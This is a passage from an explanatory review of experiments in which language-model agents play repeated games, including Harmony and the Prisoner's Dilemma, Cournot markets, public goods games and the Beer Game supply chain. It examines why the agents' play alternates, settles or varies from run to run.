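A simpler rule, that each agent does the opposite of its own last action, fits all these cases. Two agents following it alternate in phase if they open with the same action and in antiphase otherwise, and neither needs to respond to the other. If each agent independently opened with a particular letter 84% of the time and alternated from there, about 73% of pairs would be in phase, the same share as for Qwen in Harmony. Lorè and colleagues mention a tendency not to repeat the most recently written letter as one possible cause of the alternation. They did not test this explanation, and doing so would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds.

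Whatever its cause, the cycle is not a sensible adaptation to the game. In Harmony, Qwen averaged 2.37 points a round without messages and 4.68 with them, while both agents would have earned 5 by always playing A. In the other games, both agents always playing A also scores higher than alternation, except in Snowdrift, where antiphase alternation scores the same.

### Replacing the message

Lorè and colleagues then tested which part of a message steadies play. For each combination of model, game and framing, they replayed the decisions from 20 runs with messages, each time putting a different text just before the choice. The table shows how much each text changed expected switching, in percentage points, compared with deleting the message. Negative numbers mean steadier play.

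| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent's real message | −12.9 | −4.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| The agent's own message, shown as the other's | −13.1 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| The other agent's message, shown as its own | −4.4 | −1.3 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated text | −7.4 | −4.8 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the other's message | +8.2 | +0.5 | +10.9 | +6.4 |

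The unrelated text consisted of simple remarks, for example that grass is green and that seven is odd. On its own, this text gave Qwen more than half the benefit of a real message and helped Falcon slightly more than a real message did. When the prompt presented the same remarks as a message from the other agent, Qwen, Granite and Gemma became clearly less steady. So Qwen's reaction depends on both the words and their apparent source.

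For Qwen, the real message reduced probability drift (the change in the policy from round to round) by 4.2 points and action uncertainty (the randomness of each choice) by 8.7 points. The unrelated text reduced uncertainty by 6.4 points but drift by only 1 point. Lower uncertainty alone would not stop the model from alternating regularly between actions.

Granite is harder to explain. Messages cut its switching by 73.5 points in live play, but deleting the latest message in the replays made almost no difference. This may be partly because the replayed histories were already steady and left little switching to remove. Lorè and colleagues suggest that earlier messages, or the agent's own writing, may have reduced the switching. The standing instructions may also have contributed, since agents with messages received several extra paragraphs on how to use them, and these stayed in the prompt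 in every replay. A live test with the extra instructions but no messages would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the messages.

### The same message after different histories

In the second experiment, the prompt gave the other agent's last action, A or B, followed by one of two standard messages. In these messages, the other agent intended either to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or to put its own score first.

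The effect of the message on switching depended on the other agent's last action. In Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points compared with the cooperative one if that action was A, and lowered it by 24.3 points if it was B. Granite showed the same pattern, with a rise of 19.9 points after A and a drop of 12.7 after B. In Falcon, the selfish message added 39.8 points after A and made almost no difference after B. Qwen's effects were about 3 points each way.

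The interaction between message and history was about as strong in Harmony as in the other games for Falcon and Granite, and only somewhat weaker for Gemma. This complicates the idea that models become steadier when a player's message matches its actions. In Harmony, a player who wants the highest score for itself plays A, as a cooperative player would, so the two messages should lead to the same expectation. These models may be reacting more to the tone of the message, or to a learned association between A and cooperation, than to what the message implies about the next move.

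### Removing an internal direction

The third experiment intervened on the models' internal representations. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a vector, a long list of numbers. Lorè and colleagues averaged these vectors separately for prompts with the cooperative message and prompts with the selfish one. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction d. In each set of prompts, the other agent had just played A as often as B, so d does not simply reflect the other agent's last move.

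They then had agents play new Prisoner's Dilemma games with messages and removed this direction each time an agent chose an action. If h is the vector at a given layer, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · d)d,

which deletes the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. They did this in Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers, at every second layer, with 60 pairs of altered and unaltered runs per layer.

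Removal significantly increased switching in both models at layers 20, 22 and 24, but not at any layer up to the 18th. The largest effect in Qwen was at layer 22, where switching rose from 6% to 70%. The altered model alternated with little uncertainty, much as the model does without messages, rather than choosing at random. Its average uncertainty was about that of an agent that picks one action with 97% probability.

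This is good evidence that steady play in these two models depends on something in their later layers, but it is less clear what that something represents. The two messages differ in the action they favor as well as in their meaning, so d may largely encode a preference for A. The experimenters also did not remove a random direction for comparison, so they cannot rule out that other deletions at the same layers would disrupt play too. Falcon's results give some reason for this worry, because the deletion seems to do more than undo the effect of messages. Removing d at layer 20 raised Falcon's switching by 58 points, to at least 58%, which is above its 52% rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with no messages.

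### Longer games and larger models

Both Northeastern studies stop after ten rounds, so they cannot show whether the cycle or the effect of messages lasts. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a longer experiment with messages, a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%. Each defection can cause at most two switches, so agents that cooperate this much switch in fewer than a quarter of their transitions. That is compatible with the 18.9% in the September study, but it does not show what the same models would have done without messages.

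Messages can also make agents more likely to switch actions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran 15 games of 30 rounds with Gemma 3 12B for each pairing of prompts. Agents with a neutral prompt returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and they did so for most of the remaining rounds. The switching rate counts such a recovery as instability, although it is the best outcome for a pair stuck in mutual defection.

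The differences between the four small models cannot be traced to any particular training method, because the models come from four developers and differ in training data, architecture and post-training. Size does not explain the differences either, since Qwen and Falcon have about the same number of parameters and behave in opposite ways. Lorè and colleagues also excluded models trained to reason at length and told the models they tested to answer with a single letter. A model that works through the payoffs before choosing might never fall into the cycle.

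No one appears to have repeated the September experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest test is *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played 20 rounds against scripted opponents that varied in reputation, strategy and facial expression. In a Harmony game, all three models chose the better action in every round under all 18 conditions, with one run per condition. They therefore never switched actions in the game where Qwen 2.5 7B had switched 99.8% of the time. With reasoning effort at its minimum, the three models departed from the better action only once.

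Older models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) chose the better action only about 60% of the time. None of six open-weight models with 9 to 35 billion parameters chose it every time. The cycle thus seems unlikely in frontier reasoning models, at least where one action is plainly best. But the test had no text messages, and scripted opponents cannot fall into a joint cycle as two copies of a model can.

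The effect of messages also seems to vary among larger models. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had four of these models play the same four types of game for ten rounds, with 20 runs per condition and a cooperative or selfish personality assigned to each agent. They measured how often agents cooperated, not how often they switched actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated in 18% of final-round choices when they could write to each other in English, but in at least 88% when they could exchange only numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more with any kind of message than with none, even if the messages were random digits inserted by the software.

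## When play settles, and where

Ten-round games are too short to show whether play between language models ever settles. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tests this in longer games. A run ends once the model has kept the same decisions for more than 10 periods in a row, or after 150 periods. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each played three runs against an opponent that repeated its equilibrium decisions throughout, and GPT-4 settled most often and most quickly. The test misses regular cycles, since an agent that strictly alternates never makes the same decision twice in a row. It can also count an agent as settled when the agent still changes its decision occasionally but happens to go more than ten periods without a change.

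An opponent that never reacts is the easiest kind to learn about. When all players are learning, each has to predict others whose behavior changes in response to its own, so it is not obvious why play should ever settle. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which it does.

### Equilibrium of one round and of the continuing game

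A one-round equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a single round. An equilibrium of the continuing game is a set of strategies for all the remaining rounds in which no player could raise its expected total payoff by changing only its own.

Repeating a one-round equilibrium forever is always an equilibrium of the continuing game, because no player's current choice changes what the others do later. The continuing game can also have equilibria that a single round lacks, such as cooperation backed by a threat of punishment.

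How far ahead an agent looks affects where play can settle. Kang proves that agents that predict only their opponents' next actions, and best-respond to them, eventually reach an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, an agent must also predict how its opponent will react in later rounds.

### What the agents have to learn

The main theorem is about agents that look ahead in this way. It requires them to have two abilities, and Kang calls agents with both "reasonably reasoning".

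In Bayesian updating, an agent starts with a probability for each strategy its opponent might be following. After every round, it raises the probability of the strategies that made the observed action likely and lowers the rest. The starting beliefs must give positive probability to everything that can actually happen, a condition known as a grain of truth. For example, an agent that is certain its opponent always defects cannot apply Bayes' rule after seeing it cooperate.

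The other ability is approximate best response. A plan is an ε-best response if its expected payoff, given the agent's beliefs, is within ε of the best available. The agent may play badly at first, but for any ε > 0, its plans must all be ε-best responses from some point on.

Kang assumes that a language model draws one strategy at random from its beliefs and plays the best response to it, rather than calculating the best response to all its uncertainty at once. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is at most 0.02. The agent still chooses at random, but the expected loss from doing so shrinks as the evidence builds up.

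If every agent's predictions become accurate, and every agent responds almost optimally to its predictions, then each responds almost optimally to what the others will actually do. More precisely, by the theorem, for any ε, with probability one, there is a round after which expected future play stays within ε of the play that some ε-equilibrium of the remaining game would produce.

The agents eventually stop readjusting to each other because even a learner follows a fixed rule. Its starting beliefs and its methods for updating them and choosing actions together determine the probability of each action after every possible history. This rule stays the same even as the learner's actions change with the growing history. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt fits this description quite well.

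An agent's predictions about its opponent only have to be right along the path that play takes. After 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent cannot tell whether its opponent plays tit-for-tat or would defect forever after a single defection. It does not need to know, because either opponent will keep cooperating as long as the agent does, and cooperating is the best response to both if the game is likely enough to continue.

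### Self-play in five games

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model, playing against a copy of itself. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same action but each prefers a different one; a game in which two sellers can take turns running promotions; a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk; and a game between a seller who chooses quality and a buyer who chooses whether to buy. Kang ran each game 20 times with each method. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Scores cover rounds 190 to 200 of each run, a total of 220 rounds per game and method.

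The model chose its actions in one of three ways. In direct choice, it answered immediately, with reasoning turned off. In predict-then-act, a method from the 2023 study of GPT-4's reaction to a single defection, it predicted the opponent's next action before choosing its own. In the planner version, the model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list. A program then simulated possible replies to that strategy and played the one that scored best.

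The first test counted the rounds in which the pair's actions matched either a one-round equilibrium or a cooperative path chosen for the game. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in the game between seller and buyer. The measure is lenient because in the Prisoner's Dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as matches. Two agents that alternated together between the two, as Qwen 2.5 7B did in the ten-round games, would also score 100%.

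In the second test, the prompt described one cooperative strategy for each game and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Only play on that cooperative path counted toward the score. Direct choice and predict-then-act scored 0% in all five games, while the planner missed at most one round in 220. A third test withheld the payoffs, so agents had to learn them from noisy private results.

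| Game | Planner, payoffs known | Planner, payoffs unknown | Predict-then-act, payoffs unknown | Direct choice, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Seller and buyer | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

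These results show that the planner can maintain a cooperative arrangement that the prompt proposes, but not that it would find one unaided. Much of the planner's success may be due to the program that simulates the replies, since the model only names the opponent's strategy. The averages with unknown payoffs could reflect either a few runs that failed completely or occasional deviations in every run.

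### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that near-equilibrium play begins after a finite number of rounds, but not whether that number is five or five million. The experiment does not show when play settles either, because its scores start at round 190 and play may have settled long before.

The theorem also does not single out one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Play may even resemble one equilibrium in round 200 and another in round 300, and many equilibria involve taking turns or changing actions on a schedule. The theorem therefore limits how much an agent could gain by changing its strategy, but it does not guarantee steady actions or the same outcome in every run.

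Kang's analysis partly covers agents with finite context. Kang shows that when an opponent's strategy depends only on a limited number of recent rounds, an agent that remembers the same number of rounds can choose its reply as well as one that remembers more. But the agent must also accumulate evidence to learn which strategy the opponent follows. If its prompt drops the early rounds, it loses the evidence in them unless a summary preserves it.

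The theorem allows mistaken beliefs only about situations that never arise in play. Suppose two agents defect in every round, each convinced that the other would never return a cooperative move. Both may be wrong, but neither finds out, and their play matches an equilibrium exactly. The theorem no longer applies if an agent's beliefs rule out what its opponent does.

The planner version has a stricter condition on beliefs, because the agent's list of possible strategies must include the opponent's true one. In self-play the opponent is another planner, whose full rule for inferring and replying may not match any simple strategy on the list. The proof also assumes that an agent carries out its chosen plan, whereas the experimental planner makes a new guess every round. The experiment is therefore better read as a test of whether planning ahead helps than as a direct test of the theorem. Kang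 also cites evidence that language models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, but it comes mainly from settings that do not change, unlike a game against a learning opponent.

### Two firms that cut production together

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, followed two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro through such a game round by round. If the agents choose quantities x₁ and x₂, the first one's profit is

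π₁ = 15x₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂) = x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂).

In the paper, each unit is worth 15 to an agent and has a price equal to the total quantity. The payoff formula is the same as in the more familiar Cournot game, where firms have no production costs and sell at a price of 15 minus the total quantity.

As the first agent produces more, its profit changes at the rate 15 − 2x₁ − x₂. Setting this to zero gives its best response, x₁ = (15 − x₂)/2. In the one-round equilibrium, both agents respond this way and produce the same amount x, so x = (15 − x)/2. Each therefore produces 5 and earns 5 × (15 − 10) = 25.

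The joint profit is X(15 − X), where X is the total, and it is highest at X = 7.5. If two agents split that total equally, each has 3.75 and earns 3.75 × 7.5, or about 28.1.

Both agents started at a quantity of 5. In round 2, the first agent cut its quantity to 4. Over the next two rounds, it went down to 3.75 and the second agent followed to 4. By round 5, both were at 3.75. The profits below are calculated from the formula.

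| Quantities (first, second) | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 4, 5 | 24 | 30 |
| 3.75, 4 | 27.2 | 29 |
| 3.75, 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

The first agent gave up only 1 point with its opening concession and the other gained 5, so the concession was a way to signal with little loss. An agent can exploit the agreement, though, because the best response to 3.75 is 5.625, which earns 31.6 and leaves the other agent with 21.1.

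If the game had no known end, a threat to return to 5 forever would make 3.75 an equilibrium, provided that the chance of another round was at least 9/17, or about 53%. Here the agents knew when the game would end, so the only equilibrium is 5 in every round, by the same backward reasoning as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents settled for a while on a pattern that was better for both than equilibrium play, but departed from it as the end approached. In round 9 an agent raised its quantity to 4.5, and in the last round an agent moved to 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

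Yao and colleagues also forced one agent's quantity up to 5.625 in round 6. The other agent responded with 5, then returned to 3.75 when the researchers cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5. The researchers interpret the 5 as a punishment, but the agent may simply have stopped cooperating, since 5 is the one-round equilibrium quantity and choosing it earned the agent only about 0.1 points less than its best response would have.

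The paper describes the path to 3.75 as growing trust. For each choice, Yao and colleagues calculate how much weight an agent would have to place on the other's profit for that choice to be optimal. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.4 when the first agent cuts to 4, and 1 at the joint optimum. These weights restate the quantities in another form, so they are not separate evidence that the agents care about each other's profit. A selfish agent could make the same choices if it expected the other to return its concession.

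Where play settles depends heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximize only the current round's profit settled at the one-round equilibrium. Agents given no information about the number of rounds did not settle, and seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play. The cooperative prompt, printed for a related resource-sharing game, sets a cooperative state as the goal and includes instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Agents with such a prompt are partly following a plan they were given.

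Two other changes disrupted cooperation. When one agent valued the goods much more than the other, play jumped to best responses. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total quantity behaved somewhat erratically, although the total is all they need to calculate their own profit.

### Public goods games that move in opposite directions

Different models can settle into different behavior in the same game with the same prompts. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds, with 20 runs per model. In each round, each agent made a private plan, announced an action and then chose how many of its five tokens to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A contributed token returned only 0.3 to its owner. In the one-round equilibrium, nobody contributes and everyone earns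 5. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 7.5.

| Average payoff in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.17 | 5.64 | 5.86 | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.99 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 5.29 | 5.22 | 5.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.12 | 5.50 | 5.38 | 5.10 | 5.03 | 5.03 |

The average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so contributions can be calculated from these figures. Claude's average contribution rose from nothing to about 2.1 tokens, while Llama's fell from about 2 to 0.4 and GPT-5.2's ended close to zero. Only Llama and GPT-5.2 look settled. Claude's payoff was still rising in round 10, so its long-run level is unknown. The curves are also averages over 20 runs, so they could hide large differences between groups at the end.

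The prompts did not say how many rounds there would be, so the agents did not know which would be the last. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, by contrast, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) told three agents that their public goods game would last ten rounds. They averaged results over 6 runs per condition for GPT-4o, 8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10 for Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each agent either contributed 10 points or kept them, and the game multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Even at 2.9, an agent got back only 9.67 of the 10 points it contributed.

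About 40 to 60% of agents contributed at the start, and the share then declined. Disagreement within groups also fell, and was almost zero for Mistral Large by round 10. Huynh and colleagues conclude that the agents converge on not contributing, rather than falling into disorder at the end.

The fall in disagreement may not reflect coordination, because agents choosing independently also agree more often as each becomes less likely to contribute. Three such agents all make the same choice 25% of the time if each contributes with probability 0.5, and 73% of the time if the probability is 0.1. Knowing when the game would end probably reduced cooperation, but cooperation was already falling in the early rounds, and measuring the effect would require an otherwise identical game with a hidden ending. Agents prompted with a selfish personality converged on not contributing almost at once, while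 groups prompted with a cooperative one stayed divided for much longer.

### Cooperative, selfish and merely repetitive play

In another of Shi and colleagues' games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the person who eats it and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But if only one diner switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one, that diner's score rises from 3 points to 6.8.

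Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 both settled at once. Llama's groups earned an average of 2.96 in the first round and at least 2.99 in every later one, so they almost always cooperated by ordering cheaply, which any diner could have exploited. GPT-5.2's groups settled on the selfish one-round equilibrium, earning exactly 2 in every round of every run.

In the El Farol Bar game, Llama's agents almost always stayed home, which was neither cooperative nor selfish. An agent that goes to the bar earns 10 points if fewer than half of the five agents go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home gets 0. Llama's payoffs imply that in 1,000 choices an agent went to the bar only once, and earned 10. In every other round, any one agent could have gained 10 points by going, without reducing the others' payoffs. The agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home, so each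 may have been avoiding the crowd it expected from the others' announcements. But they kept staying home even after seeing, round after round, that the bar had been empty.

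## How small differences grow along a supply chain

In the games described so far, a round affects later rounds only through the history that the agents read. In a supply chain, a bad decision also leaves behind surplus stock, unfilled orders or goods in transit that other firms may have to deal with for weeks. A small difference between two runs can therefore become a large one.

### The Beer Game

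The supply-chain game introduced earlier is a version of the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. Its players are a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor, who order cases of beer each week, and a factory, which decides how many to produce. In the version that Long and colleagues gave to language models, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and shipped beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week. A firm that cannot fill an order owes the missing cases, called its backlog, and each costs 1.00 a week until it ships.

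Each agent's prompt lists its stock, its backlog, the order it has just received, the last order it placed and its last delivery. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the agents cannot communicate. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

Players often neglect their pipeline stock, which is the beer they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player's stock is six cases too low, and the player orders six extra cases, which take three weeks to arrive. A player who looks only at the warehouse sees the same gap in each of the next two weeks and orders another six each time, so 18 extra cases arrive to fill a gap of six.

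*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) summarizes two classic experiments on why orders swing in supply chains. In 1989, John Sterman found that people's orders swing because they do not fully account for goods they have ordered but not yet received. In 2006, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players the distribution of demand and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders, such as changing prices. They found that orders still varied more further up the chain, partly because players neglected goods already on order.

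### One excessive order, week by week

In this hypothetical example, customers buy four cases every week, and every firm orders four until week 10, when the retailer orders six by mistake. Each of the other three firms orders what its customer has just ordered, plus any increase since the week before, because it expects to need more stock. It likewise subtracts any decrease. If the result is below zero, it orders nothing and subtracts the remainder from later orders.

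| Orders in week | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distributor | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Factory | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In week 11, the wholesaler receives an order for six cases, two more than the week before, so it orders eight. The distributor sees a jump from four to eight in week 12 and orders 12. In week 13, the factory sees a jump from four to 12 and starts producing 20. The retailer's two extra cases have become 16 extra cases at the factory, which then produces nothing for three weeks.

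If the retailer makes this mistake in half of all runs, the variance between runs is 1 for its order in week 10, 4 for the wholesaler's in week 11, 16 for the distributor's in week 12 and 64 for the factory's in week 13. This growth in run-to-run variance is called agent bullwhip. It occurs here even though the three upstream firms follow a fixed rule and make no random choices.

### Thirty runs of the same game

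In May 2026, Long and colleagues reported running the 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, none of which had been trained for the task. Demand, prompts and rules were identical in every run.

| Model | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |
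| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |

The paper's text gives a range of 26% to 45%, but Llama's 52% matches the mean and standard deviation in the same table. With 30 runs per model, the difference between 45% and 52% could easily be chance. Qwen's costs were lower and more consistent than those of the other two models, although its worst run still cost 80% more than its average. The worst runs for GPT-5 mini and Llama cost about 2.2 times their averages.

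A model with a low coefficient of variation can still perform badly. In 20-week games, GPT-4o mini had a coefficient of 13%, compared with 46% for Llama 4 Maverick, but its mean cost was 7,093, compared with Llama's 2,080. Their standard deviations were almost the same, at about 920 and 960.

Long and colleagues also compared the models with student teams at Georgia Tech. Six teams that played for 25 weeks had costs between 1,582.5 and 14,755, a wider relative spread than any of the three models had. The researchers excluded a seventh team, whose cost was 79,878.5. But each team was made up of different people, while all runs of a model used the same model. A few very expensive games also raise the human average, and four of the six teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average.

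Differences between runs of one model are a poor substitute for differences between people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave older models the same tasks as human participants in nine operations experiments, including a Beer Game. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect but did not match the spread of human responses.

For Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues also plotted each firm's weekly orders. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed more still. The spread at each firm also grew over time, so the agents did not become steadier with experience, even though they received feedback on their costs.

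Replacing some of the agents with fixed rules would help to show where the variance starts. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beer Game in which a model runs only the retailer and fixed equations run the other three firms.

### When demand never changes

Although demand was the same in all 30 runs, its jump from four to eight cases in week 5 could have contributed to the differences between them. The jump forced every agent to adjust, and agents can adjust differently in different runs.

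Long and colleagues therefore also ran the game with customers buying four cases every week. Each agent could have matched demand exactly by ordering four cases every week, but orders still differed between runs, modestly at the retailer and more widely further up the chain and in later weeks. So the agents' own decisions are enough to create variance that grows along the chain.

### Votes over 10 and 100 samples

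A common way to make a model more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 samples and then with 100. Neither sample size reduced the variation between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median of the samples gave similar results.

They argue that voting removes random noise around a decision but cannot correct a faulty ordering rule. If most samples order too much in response to a backlog or fail to account for pipeline stock, the winning order will have the same error. This explains why voting might not lower the chain's costs, but not fully why the runs still differ. Even with a faulty rule, all 30 runs would be identical if the vote always gave the same order in the same situation, so some randomness must have survived the voting.

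Voting over repeated samples can still leave some randomness when two orders are almost equally likely. If a model would order eight cases with probability 0.51 and 16 with probability 0.49, a vote over 100 samples picks eight only about 58% of the time. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the vote picks the more likely order about 98% of the time. But four agents make 100 decisions in 25 weeks. If every decision had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the chance that all 100 votes would pick the more likely order is only a little more than 10%.

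After one unexpected order, the agents face different stocks and backlogs, and a rule that overreacts will enlarge the difference. Long and colleagues show this amplification in a mathematical model. Each firm forecasts demand by giving weight λ to the latest order and 1 − λ to its previous forecast, then aims for enough stock to cover θ weeks. A random error in this target represents the language model's inconsistency. If the target is one case too high for a single week, the firm orders one case too many that week and one too few the next, so its own errors add twice their variance to its orders. The next firm up then multiplies the variance it receives by at least

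Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

With θ = 4 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 2. If the errors have a variance of 1 at every firm, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer, 6 at the wholesaler, 14 at the distributor and 29 at the factory, to the nearest whole number. Halving the error variance at every firm would halve all four figures, but the factory's would still be more than 14 times the retailer's. The calculation allows negative orders and ignores shortages at suppliers, so it shows how the variance grows but doesn't predict how large the effect would be in the real game.

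The model explains why any remaining noise still grows as it moves up the chain, but not why taking the median did not reduce the overall variation. If the samples were spread normally around one preferred order, the median of 100 would have less than 2% of the variance of a single sample. The lack of a reduction suggests that the language model often switches between quite different orders, or that the chain greatly enlarges even tiny differences. Giving the language model one recorded situation many times and counting how often the median changes would help to distinguish these explanations.

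A faulty rule is therefore probably one cause, because it amplifies differences, but it cannot be the only one. Training a model for the task steadies the orders, as a later section describes. That fits the researchers' explanation, but training could also work by making the model's answers less random.

### A limit on spending

Limiting spending worked much better than voting. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget equal to twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, so if a case costs one unit of the budget, an agent can order at most 368.

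For Qwen-3 4B, the limit cut the mean cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%. These figures imply that, with the limit, the mean cost was about 1,240 and the worst run cost about 1,570. The coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 12%, and the standard deviation fell from 406 to about 150.

The budget cap stops an agent from placing one huge order after another when it runs out of stock. It doesn't directly change the agent's ordering rule, but the prompt has a field for budget information, so agents may also order more cautiously because they know about the limit. An agent that spends too much early may be unable to order what it needs later.

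The benefit of a budget varies between models and game lengths. In 20-week games, a budget reduced mean costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, though Llama's coefficient of variation fell only from 46% to 37%. Mean costs fell by just 3% for a small Qwen model, which the paper calls Qwen-3 4B in its text and Qwen2.5 3B in its table.

The researchers set this limit using the total demand for the whole game, which a real firm would have to forecast. If customers bought twice as much as the firm expected, the same budget would cover their purchases but leave nothing for building up stock. If they bought much less, the budget would allow many unnecessary orders. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a limit can be too loose to help or so tight that it does harm.

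### Repeatability in other supply-chain games

A smaller experiment from November 2026 shows how much results can change when researchers repeat a game. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents ran a supply chain for 12 periods. Unlike in the Beer Game, customers do not wait for unfilled orders, so the firm loses those sales. In one condition, a fire stopped production at the supplier, the firm furthest up the chain, for three periods.

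Amar ran this condition twice with GPT-6 Luna, a small reasoning model, using the same three demand sequences and prompts. For each run, the table shows the variance of each firm's orders over the 12 periods, divided by the variance of customer demand.

| Demand sequence | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0, then 13.6 | 10.5, then 65.2 | 88.6, then 132.6 | 8.0, then 134.2 |
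| 2 | 6.3, then 8.5 | 5.9, then 36.6 | 6.9, then 113.4 | 6.6, then 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2, then 14.3 | 14.2, then 13.7 | 83.1, then 52.2 | 94.2, then 28.0 |

Between the two runs of each sequence, the retailer's figure never changed by more than 35%, while the supplier's rose almost 17-fold on the first sequence and fell by 70% on the third. The figure is a classical bullwhip measure calculated within each run, and it becomes less repeatable up the chain. Two runs per sequence are too few to show how common such large differences are.

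Such differences can reverse a study's conclusions. In the second set of runs, the fire seemed to raise Luna's average factory figure from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first set, the figure was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, although some of the games without the fire included failed calls to the model. The software recorded each failed call as an order of zero, so technical faults looked like erratic decisions. In the first set of DeepSeek games, 22 of 288 calls failed.

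Luna and DeepSeek also ordered in batches, placing no order in 39% to 60% of their decisions even though the game has no fixed cost per order. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. If a model is about equally likely to order nothing or 24 cases, a chance difference in one period can have a large effect, and a majority vote could go either way. It is unclear whether Qwen-3 4B also orders in batches, so batching is only a possible reason that voting failed in the Beer Game.

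*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran each version of a 20-period Beer Game 32 times and concluded that DeepSeek and GPT models order much more steadily than people. In teams made up of a single model, the mean variance of orders was between 29 and 58, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two human samples. But a few extreme cases greatly raised the human means. The medians were 12 to 23 for the models and 20 and 31 for the people, so the difference was much smaller in typical games.

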